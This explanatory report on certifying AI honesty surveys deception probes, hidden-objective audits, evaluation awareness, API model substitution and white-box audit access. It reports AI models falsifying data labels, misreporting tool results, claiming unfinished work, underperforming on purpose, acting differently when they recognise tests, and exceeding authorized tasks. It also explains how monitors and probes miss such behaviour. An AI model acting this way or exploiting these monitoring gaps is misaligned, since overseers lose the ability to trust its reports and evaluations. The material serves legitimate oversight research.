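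To test likelihood separately, the researchers gave a model examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, which made it more likely to answer the next question wrongly. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.399 on this test. In another test, the prompt gave the model a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but didn't tell the model to state this belief. One probe's output matched the character's belief every time.

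Two probes' results barely changed when both answers followed the character's prompt. One of these probes was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so the prompt couldn't reveal which reply was honest. Its AUROC was still only 0.032, where chance is 0.5, on the test where following the prompt conflicted with telling the truth. Training on such pairs removes one misleading cue from the examples but not the others.

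Von Klinski and colleagues didn't test a judge that reads only text, but one would probably have done well. They kept only the characters' answers that a language model found to clearly contradict the facts, so a judge that knew the facts would only need to check each answer against them. For this kind of role-play, an auditor with no internal access may do better than one who relies on a poor probe.

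EleutherAI dealt with the problem by using its one remaining probe only under narrow conditions. It suggests that a judge could learn when an internal signal is informative, much as a doctor uses a patient's history to interpret a test result. Such a judge would need the transcript as well as the activations.

### Lies that the transcript can't reveal

Internal access should be most valuable when nothing in the text reveals a lie. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 partly to cover such cases. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets. The lies concern either the outside world or the model's own abilities, actions or rules, and they result from instructions, pressure or training.

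Cooney and colleagues report that both the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions were close to chance in many of these settings. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), every detector failed most where the transcript alone couldn't show the lie. A probe would be useful in those settings, but the probes available in 2025 didn't reliably detect the lies either.

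A probe can score well simply because the lies are obvious. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) therefore proposes measuring how much a monitor that reads the transcript improves when it is also given the probe's scores. This improvement is called the black-to-white boost. If a monitor's AUROC is 0.90 without the probe and 0.92 with it, the boost is 0.02, even if the probe has an AUROC of 0.95 by itself. In that case, most of the information the probe provides was already available to the monitor in the transcript.

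The boost estimates what an outside auditor loses by not having the probe, which is close to what she wants to know. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* summarises work of this kind as showing that white-box access helps less than hoped when the transcript already settles the answer. A small boost on easy lies therefore doesn't show that internal access is worth little on hard ones. The same objection applies to EleutherAI's gain of 0.019, since its black-box detector left little room for improvement on Iris.

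A large boost from a white-box tool can also be misleading, because the tool may work only by getting the model to say something that a better prompt would also have drawn out. The same paper credits a project called Pando with naming this the elicitation confounder. To rule it out, researchers have to make the black-box prompts as well designed as the white-box tools.

### Searching for a hidden objective

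An auditor may have no suspect statement to check, and may instead want to know whether a model has a hidden goal or habit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find one. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders used in training, and to refuse to admit it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

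This is some of the most direct evidence that outside auditors are at a disadvantage, but it comes from four teams and one model. It also doesn't show that access to the weights made the difference, because the successful teams had the training data too. A provider could let an auditor search the training data without giving her the weights, though it may be just as reluctant to share the data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the test thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always hold an ordinary conversation with the model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded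 if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Internal access needed? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with help from a second model | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with help | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with help | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

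The second model wrote many varied prompts for each tool and returned all the results. Without that help, the same three tools were no better than conversation alone. Steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

Most of the black-box gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, so this result conflicts less with that of Marks and colleagues than it first appears to. Having such a model continue plain text outside a conversation tends to bring out that kind of material, and this method succeeded on more than 80% of these models. The other models had learned from example conversations. The hardest group of these had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, and on that group no tool, with or without internal access, improved on ordinary conversation by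 more than 2.1 percentage points.

The white-box tools did help on the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one case, the investigator identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can interpret, and in 15 of 16 with a black-box tool.

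These figures depend on the investigator as well as the tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest it may narrow as investigators improve. A skilled human team might learn much more from the same readings.

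A customer of GPT-6 Astra may also lack the three best tools. They don't require activations, but they do require an API that lets her write outside her own side of the conversation. If the provider doesn't allow that, her results would be closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention another audit, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperform. That makes sense, because a wrong answer from a capable model hiding its ability can look just like a wrong answer from a weak one. A judge that checks facts can confirm that the answer is wrong but can't tell which kind of model gave it.

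### How the labels favour some detectors

To count a detector's successes, researchers first have to establish which statements are lies, and the method they choose affects which detector does best.

| Study | How the researchers identified lies or hidden behaviour | What this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues, organisms | The reasoning stated the hidden belief | Judges that read reasoning |
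| Aletheia's Quest | The reply contradicted the model's consistent answers, mostly on familiar facts | Judges that check facts |
| von Klinski and colleagues | The character's answer clearly contradicted the facts | Judges that check facts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The model showed the behaviour that training had instilled | Any tool that reveals the behaviour, whether or not the model is aware of it |

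The last row matters because a model's false denial is a lie only if the model knows it is false. Cooney and colleagues doubt that Llama 3.3 70B suits such tests. They asked the ordinary version, which has no hidden behaviour, about four of the AuditBench behaviours, and it falsely confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If Llama is this unreliable about itself, some of the trained models' denials may be honest mistakes, which a lie detector should not flag. Taylor and colleagues similarly say that their underperforming models probably don't think of themselves as underperforming.

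Some labels in Liars' Bench may be wrong. In one part of the benchmark, models answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gave the right one in a harmless setting. For Llama's responses, Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct. It disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects the published results. If every disputed lie were an honest answer, a perfect detector would flag only 66% of the supposed lies, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.83 even with no false alarms. Mislabelling may therefore explain part of the detectors' poor record on this benchmark.

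A fairer comparison would identify the lies by a method that none of the competing detectors uses. The translation test for the gender secret comes close, because the model's belief shows in a French verb ending while the detectors examine a separate denial. But Cooney and colleagues say that making a belief visible to one method may also make it easier for others to find.

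## Whether test results hold for the deployed model

An honesty certificate is about the model customers use, but the evidence for it comes from tests. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, the API may serve something other than what the laboratory tested, and customers may make requests the laboratory never tested.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed each transcript to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it misbehaves. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", reasoning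 about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

| Sign of awareness in GPT-5.2 | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning includes metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but it seldom wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. The share of tests in which awareness influenced its behaviour could be anywhere between these two rates, or lower. A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment.

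Training can also change how often a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked o3, an earlier reasoning model, through one stage of its training. Statements that a scenario was an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples, although this stage included no alignment exercises. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming then fell from 54.9% late in that stage to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing about being graded.

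Newer models often express awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception. According to OpenAI's system card, the model's reasoning expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting.

### Why awareness weakens a good score more than a bad one

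In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and it sometimes repeated the false claims when a human asked about them. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. This looks like a large improvement in honesty.

But suppose that Astra never falsifies labels when it recognises a test. If it recognised half of the runs as tests, it falsified labels in 0.34% of the rest, which is still low. If it recognised 99% of them, it falsified labels in 17% of the rest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given the model's high awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

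The same reasoning applies when a test finds no lies. If a model recognises 99% of a laboratory's 3,000 prompts as tests, only its answers to the other 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Those 30 honest answers support an upper bound on the lie rate of about 10%, instead of the 0.1% that all 3,000 would support.

Test awareness casts much less doubt on Sol's result, because a model trying to look honest has no reason to falsify labels when it thinks someone is watching. But a bad score can still be misleading. OpenAI points out that a model may behave carelessly because it thinks it is in a toy environment. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked outside targets in simulated security exercises and often considered whether the environment was simulated. The institute doesn't yet know how much these considerations influenced the attacks.

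In another test, OpenAI planted decoy servers near very difficult hacking tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up was easy to recognise as a test, and that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. This is a good reason to doubt Astra's result, but little reason to discount Sol's attacks.

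Experiments differ on how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but when researchers weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, its rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%. This experiment is valuable because it changed awareness directly, though it measured misbehaviour in general and not only lying. According to the American think tank AEI, Apollo found that GPT-5 was more prone to deception when it didn't notice it was being evaluated.

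*Trilemma* (2026) studied agents that had to choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. Two DeepSeek models deceived at similar rates whether or not they suspected a test. This is weak evidence that suspicion makes no difference, because the agents suspected a test in 31 of the 40 relevant cases, leaving only nine for comparison.

An auditor with only API access could vary the cues that suggest a test. She could present the same delivery records once as a numbered exam question and once as an untidy email from a buyer, then compare how often the model misreports them. A higher rate with the email would suggest that the model is less honest when it doesn't appear to be tested. Equal rates would be only weak evidence that test results hold in deployment, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

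A developer can make tests more realistic by using real conversations. In what they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues cut off ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. With GPT-5.2, all three signs of awareness appeared in the simulations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

The method worked less well for Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, where another model had to simulate the results of tool calls. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these simulations, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model wrote that it might be in a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Written awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement,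 but this check can't exclude tasks where Astra recognised the simulation without writing so.

### Testing which model an API serves

A certificate is also worthless if the API serves a different model from the one tested. A company that hosts someone else's model could save money by quantizing it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, or by substituting a smaller model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how an outsider might detect such changes.

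The auditor can check for a substituted model by running a benchmark and comparing the score with the published one. This works well when the substitute is much weaker, but a quantized model may score almost the same, and the provider can make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the substitute. The auditor also needs to know the temperature used for the published score, since a higher temperature can lower accuracy too.

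The auditor can also ask the same questions many times through the API and on a copy she trusts, then compare the distributions of outputs. The table gives two examples. In the first, the advertised model answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly and the substitute answers 78%. In the second, the advertised model gives a particular answer to one prompt 40% of the time and the substitute gives it 25% of the time. The sample sizes in the table give her an 80% chance of detecting each difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

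| Test | Substitute handles every request | Substitute handles one request in five |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, against a known reference | 3,200 questions | 79,000 questions |
| Answers to one prompt, against a trusted copy | 150 answers from each | 4,100 answers from each |

When the substitute handles only a fifth of requests, the difference is a fifth as large, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many samples. Rate limits and cost usually rule that out for benchmarks.

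Better statistical tests make it easier to check whether an API is serving the expected model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method in which the auditor generates several replies to each prompt with her own copy of the model, scores them, and finds where the API's reply ranks among them. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, and a standard test measures how far the observed ranks depart from a uniform distribution. This method was better than earlier ones at detecting when a provider had replaced Google's Gemma 2 9B with a 4-bit version, including when the replacement handled only some requests.

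Token probabilities are even more informative. Two models may both answer "three", but one may give it a probability of 0.91 and the other 0.84, and a single reply contains many such numbers. The auditor must allow for small differences caused by hardware and software. She can't use this method on GPT-6 Astra because it doesn't return token probabilities.

A greater obstacle is that these methods need a trusted reference, and nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of Astra. An auditor could save a large set of Astra's answers on the day of certification and compare later answers with them. The comparison could show that the model had changed, but not that it was the advertised model when it was certified. It would also miss a change that affected only unusual prompts. For example, an update could cause the model to flatter clients who ask for a clean report without changing its answers to general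 questions. The auditor should also repeat the honesty tests.

### Updates, routing and expiry

A model's behaviour can change without any fraud. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) warned that the production model's results might differ slightly from the published ones because of system updates, final parameters and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). A change that is slight for average performance could still push a model over the limit if its certificate allows only one lie in 1,000 statements.

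The instructions a model is given matter especially for its honesty. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for deception without the standard prompt it uses in its own products to discourage deception, so ChatGPT users might find the model more honest than the tests suggest. API customers who write their own instructions don't necessarily have that prompt, and their instructions might make the model less honest.

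Some products also switch between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that chose a model for each request and learned continuously from signals such as users switching models. After users reached their limits, smaller versions handled the remaining requests. Suppose the main model lies in 0.1% of its replies and the small one in 1%. If the small one handles a tenth of the replies, the overall rate is 0.19%, almost double the rate certified for the main model. API customers could avoid the router by choosing the GPT-5 reasoning model directly.

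A model's rate of misbehaviour in real use can change a great deal while its name stays the same. For the median kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. They note that updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may have contributed, and the kinds of request also change over time.

A certificate should lapse when the provider changes the weights, the instructions it adds, the routing or the default reasoning settings. Outsiders can't see most of these changes, so unless the provider supplies cryptographic proof of which model ran, a certificate also needs an expiry date and regular retesting. If an auditor checked 300 independent statements a week and could recognise every lie, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one if the lie rate rose to 1%. The chance would be only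 45% if the rate rose to 0.2%, twice the certified limit of 0.1%. Weekly checks of that size can catch large changes, but they are too small to show that the model still meets the certified limit.

### What developers find in real conversations

Studying real use covers requests that testers would not think to write. Williams and colleagues used a language model to label the last reply in each of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5. The table shows how many replies per 100,000 fell into the categories most relevant to honesty.

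| What the model did | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Presented something as true although its reasoning indicated it wasn't | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claimed to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Presented uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstated or invented the results of tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
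| Claimed to be working in the background when it wasn't | 16.0 | 8.3 |

The behavior in the first row is the closest to lying as this report defines it. GPT-5.4 did this in about one reply in 310, so someone who received 20 typical replies a day would encounter it about once every two weeks. GPT-5.4 also misreported tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which is a strong reason not to transfer a certificate from one version to the next.

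These rates may not apply to the supplier report. Williams and colleagues excluded API traffic, business accounts and conversations with attached files. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Coding agents have similar faults. A secondary account, AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, reports that OpenAI's monitor found deception and concealed uncertainty each in less than 1% of its internal coding traffic. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged lower-severity misbehaviour of all kinds, often overstated confidence or exaggerated success, in 13.62% of Astra's runs and 19.46% of Sol's. These simulated rates cover more kinds of misbehaviour than the live ones, so the two aren't comparable.

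Real use also reveals faults that nobody thought to test for. The browser trick in the table, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The user could reasonably believe that the model had looked something up when it had only done a calculation. Williams and colleagues show that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found this behaviour before release. They also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. If their search catches anything that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out new kinds more common than about three in 100,000. The search would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

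### Why labels from real use are weaker

In a test with a planted record, such as the log with three failed tests, the auditor knows what the model saw and what it should have reported. In a real conversation, a grader often has to infer both. If the grader wrongly flagged one honest reply in 1,000, about 100 of the 322 replies in the table's first row would be honest ones. OpenAI had validated its graders, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

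A monitor can estimate the overall rate of deception well even when its individual labels are unreliable, because false flags and missed cases offset each other. AEI reports that OpenAI's monitor found deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. About 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the real cases. If those accuracy figures apply to the responses behind the reported rates, 1,000 flags would include 810 real cases out of a true total of about 964. The estimated rate would be almost right, although about 190 of the flagged responses would contain no deceptive reasoning.

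The first row has a more serious problem, because a reply counts only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement is false. A model that stopped writing such admissions would seem more honest even if it lied just as often. Since Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, a lower rate for Astra would be hard to interpret.

Developers can test their methods by predicting rates before they look at the production data. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues closely predicted the rate of misreported tool results (198.2 per 100,000 against an actual 206.8), but their predictions were far too low for fabricated facts (127.2 against 322.3) and calculator hacking (1.7 against 35.2). Across all 20 categories combined, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come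 from differences between the simulation and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

Outsiders can use a weaker version of the same method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had newer models write the final replies in 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real rates. Generating that many replies would cost about $8,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, assuming 2,000 output tokens per reply. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside auditor would also have to grade replies without the model's reasoning, which increased the average error for categories such as deception from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. An error of that size is acceptable for a rough warning, but a certificate that allowed a rate of 0.1% could be given to a model whose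 real rate was 0.3%.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

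Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training the model to finish more of its work may therefore have made it more likely to exceed its instructions, although OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

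Outsiders could have seen almost none of this themselves. Customers never got access to the model, and the press reports give no rates. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which it notes the original *Wall Street Journal* report didn't name. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the model misreported its actions in 2% of runs or 40%, or whether it recognised the tests.

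If OpenAI had released the model, customers could have detected some of the misreporting by comparing the model's reports with their own tool logs. If the share of tasks with a false report had risen from 1% to 3%, a customer would have needed about 770 tasks from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase. A large firm could collect that many quickly, but only after relying on the new model for real work.

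OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. To certify it, an auditor would want its results on the same two evaluations, the number of runs, and the share of runs in which it showed signs of recognising the test. Only OpenAI can supply the GPT-6.1 Astra results for comparison.

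## Internal evidence without access to the weights

Outsiders who can't read a closed model's activations may still get some evidence about them. They could study an open model instead, rely on readings that the provider publishes, or trust evaluators who have been given internal access. The provider could also issue cryptographic proof tied to the activations.

### Studying an open model in place of a closed one

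Suppose an auditor gives the same delivery records to gpt-oss and GPT-6 Astra, and both write that no deliveries were late. She runs a probe on gpt-oss and finds no sign of deception. To conclude from this that Astra was honest too, she has to assume that both models arrived at the sentence in the same way.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how similar models are in this respect. They compared eleven models from four families, the open Llama and Qwen and the closed GPT and Gemini. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a benchmark in which each question comes with a passage to read. For each prompt x, they calculated the log-odds of the answer:

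ℓ(x) = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The log-odds of "yes" over "no" require only two token probabilities, but they also measure something inside the model. At the last layer, a model scores each possible next token by multiplying its activations z by a set of weights u for that token. Converting the scores to log probabilities subtracts a term that is the same for every token and that the API doesn't reveal. Subtracting the log probability of "no" from that of "yes" cancels this term and leaves z · (u_yes − u_no). The log-odds therefore show how far the activations lie along one of the thousands of directions in which they can vary.

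To see what an answer depended on, the researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change, which they call the attribution:

Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

For example, suppose two models both give a probability of 0.9 to "yes" when asked whether any delivery was late, which makes their log-odds 2.2. The auditor then deletes the sentence about a delay in March. The first model's probability falls to 0.6 and the second's only to 0.88, so the attributions, measured as drops in log-odds, are 1.8 and 0.2. Only the first model relied much on that sentence.

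The table shows how well one model's measurements predicted another's on BoolQ. An r² of 1 means a straight-line formula predicts the other model's measurements perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help at all.

| What the researchers compared | Median r² across pairs of models |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a word | 0.168 |
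| Attention, meaning which parts of the prompt the network draws on (open models only) | 0.904 |
| One model's attention against another's sentence attributions | 0.002 |

Models that give the same answer often differ in which sentences influenced it. Measurement noise doesn't explain the difference, because repeated measurements showed that, even with noise, the sentence attributions could have reached an r² of at least 0.913.

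The gap between answers and reasons arises partly from how the researchers pooled the questions. Two competent models will both lean towards "yes" on one group of questions and "no" on the other, which raises the first figure in the table. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the r² was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for attributions. Among those that both models also got right, it was lower for answers (0.214) than for attributions (0.559). An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying findings from one model to another. The reversal casts doubt on whether such agreement is necessary, and the current abstract doesn't repeat the claim.

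The internal signals were even less useful. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models but barely predicted which sentences influenced another model. The best internal signal tested was how closely deleting a sentence moved the activations towards "yes" or "no", which accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in another model's attributions. An auditor would learn more about a closed model by deleting sentences from its prompts than by looking inside an open one.

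A surrogate can still help with easy cases. When one sentence in the passage strongly supported Qwen 2.5 14B's answer, Qwen identified the sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, and chance was 29%. On the other two thirds of the prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

None of these tests concerned lying, and matching answers are particularly weak evidence of matching beliefs. The flatterer and the misreader in the supplier example give the same answer whenever the prompt hints at a clean report. If the surrogate were the misreader and the closed model the flatterer, a perfect probe would correctly find the surrogate honest, and the auditor would wrongly clear the closed model. Deleting the hint would expose the difference, but the auditor could do that through the API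 without a surrogate.

To rely on the surrogate's activations, she would have to show that a probe's score on the surrogate predicts lying in the closed model, and she would need known lies from the closed model to do that. Results already vary widely between open models. The method Al Zami and colleagues used to find a deception direction worked well on Llama but did worse than chance on Qwen.

She couldn't repeat the study by Chlenski and colleagues on the models she cares about. The study excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither gives users token probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't either. She could estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling, but measuring one near 0.9 to within 0.05 takes about 140 answers. Testing a 40-sentence prompt and its 40 shortened versions would therefore take about 5,700 answers. At 2,000 tokens an answer and $40 per million output tokens,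 that would cost about $460 for a single yes-or-no question. The researchers haven't yet extended their method to free text such as a report.

### What providers find in their own models

Providers don't need a surrogate, because they can read the activations of the model they sell. Anthropic does this before release and describes some of the results in its system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic examined isolated cases of deception by omission, in which the model left out troubling information about the company or troubling instructions it had received after a software fault. It then monitored which internal features were active in these cases. Buyers most need help with this kind of deception, because a fact-checking judge would find no false sentence in a report that only leaves things out.

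The same card has a section on the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model represents the two similarly, a feature its developer labelled "deception" may also respond to harmless fiction, as some probes on open models do.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic weakened the internal signals associated with being tested, then tested the altered model for deception and sycophancy. It also estimated how often the model suspected a test without mentioning it in its output. Both checks address the concern that GPT-6 Astra's good results may reflect its awareness of being tested. An API customer cannot run either check.

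Anthropic went further in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an outside summary of the card, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic then used gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change the output, to find the features that influenced the model's behavior. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from training and looked for features related to deception, distress and the exploitation of flawed graders.

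These readings revealed things that the model's text did not. When Mythos Preview broke rules, features for concealment and manipulation were regularly active even if its written reasoning showed no sign of them, according to *Section 4a*. In about 29% of the transcripts from one kind of audit, the model's internals also represented the possibility that it was being tested, though its text did not mention this. Anthropic used similar methods on Claude Opus 4.7, which it released the same month.

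The findings are good evidence that reading a model's text can miss concealment, but much weaker evidence that a model is honest when the features are inactive. Most of the striking cases involve actions that were already bad, while a certificate depends on what happens in ordinary cases. If concealment is rare in ordinary use, most activations of a "concealment" feature could be false alarms.

Outsiders can verify little of this. If Anthropic publishes a prompt, a customer can check whether the released model behaves as described, but she can't check which features were active. She would need the rate at which each feature responds to honest text, the examples behind its label, and the identity of the version Anthropic examined. The version matters because the autoencoder for Mythos Preview came from a snapshot taken during post-training, which may differ from the model Anthropic served.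 Full access also doesn't give the provider a supply of known lies. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider this lack the main obstacle to testing any deception detector.

### The argument for letting auditors inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors should be able to make such readings themselves. Their central point is that queries can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. Auditors with internal access can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures. They can also disturb the activations directly, which may cause failures that are hard to trigger with prompts, and fine-tune the model to test for hidden abilities.

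They also warn that black-box results can mislead. A developer that knows the tests can change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A customer can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of any filters on its inputs and outputs, so she may credit the model with caution that comes from a filter. The explanations models give for their decisions also tend not to match how they reached those decisions.

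In one of their examples, an auditor tests for sycophancy by checking whether a model panders to users according to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said she was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of fair-looking answers. In the supplier report example, the auditor could similarly search the activations for any trace of the hint about a clean report. But a capable model's activations will almost certainly encode what its prompt contains, so the auditor will almost always find a trace, and finding one doesn't show that the model acted on the hint. The test could clear a model only if she found no trace.

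Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. For assessing honesty, this may be as useful as access to the activations. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights.

Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access is stronger for finding faults than for certifying honesty. The best probes on open models still miss many lies when an auditor allows few false alarms, and access to a closed model wouldn't make them more accurate. Casper and colleagues themselves say that white-box access is necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

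### Security and trade secrets

Developers' main objection is that wider access makes leaks more likely. A stolen model would expose its owner's trade secrets and could help criminals or hostile states. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, take this risk seriously, especially for remote audits, where attackers might steal the model or interfere with the evaluation. They describe current outside evaluations as largely "asking a machine whether it is safe", and they favour deeper access despite the risk.

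Casper and colleagues answer the objection with safeguards from other industries. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, and could sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues think these safeguards could make the risk comparable to that from employees, who may even be more likely to pass on what they know because competitors try to recruit them. They also suspect that developers have less respectable reasons for refusing, since an audit could reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose a company to lawsuits.

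In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to it, so feasibility is no longer much of an objection. The disagreement is now mostly about what evaluators may see on site.

A developer could also let auditors run their own tools on a model without giving them a copy of it. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto* white-box access. In one version, the auditor gets full access to a mock model and mock data, develops her tests on them, and submits the code for the developer to run on the real model. For the supplier report, she could submit a method for training a probe, a set of labelled examples and the report. The developer would train the probe on the real model's activations and return only the probe's scores.

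The scores can leak information too. A linear probe returns w · x + b, where x is the list of activations for a token and the auditor chooses w and b. If x contains 8,000 numbers, she can recover all of them by submitting 8,000 probes with linearly independent w for the same token. A developer could prevent this by limiting the number of probes and returning only "flagged" or "not flagged" for each statement. A test of 3,000 statements would then reveal at most 3,000 bits, far too few to reconstruct a large model.

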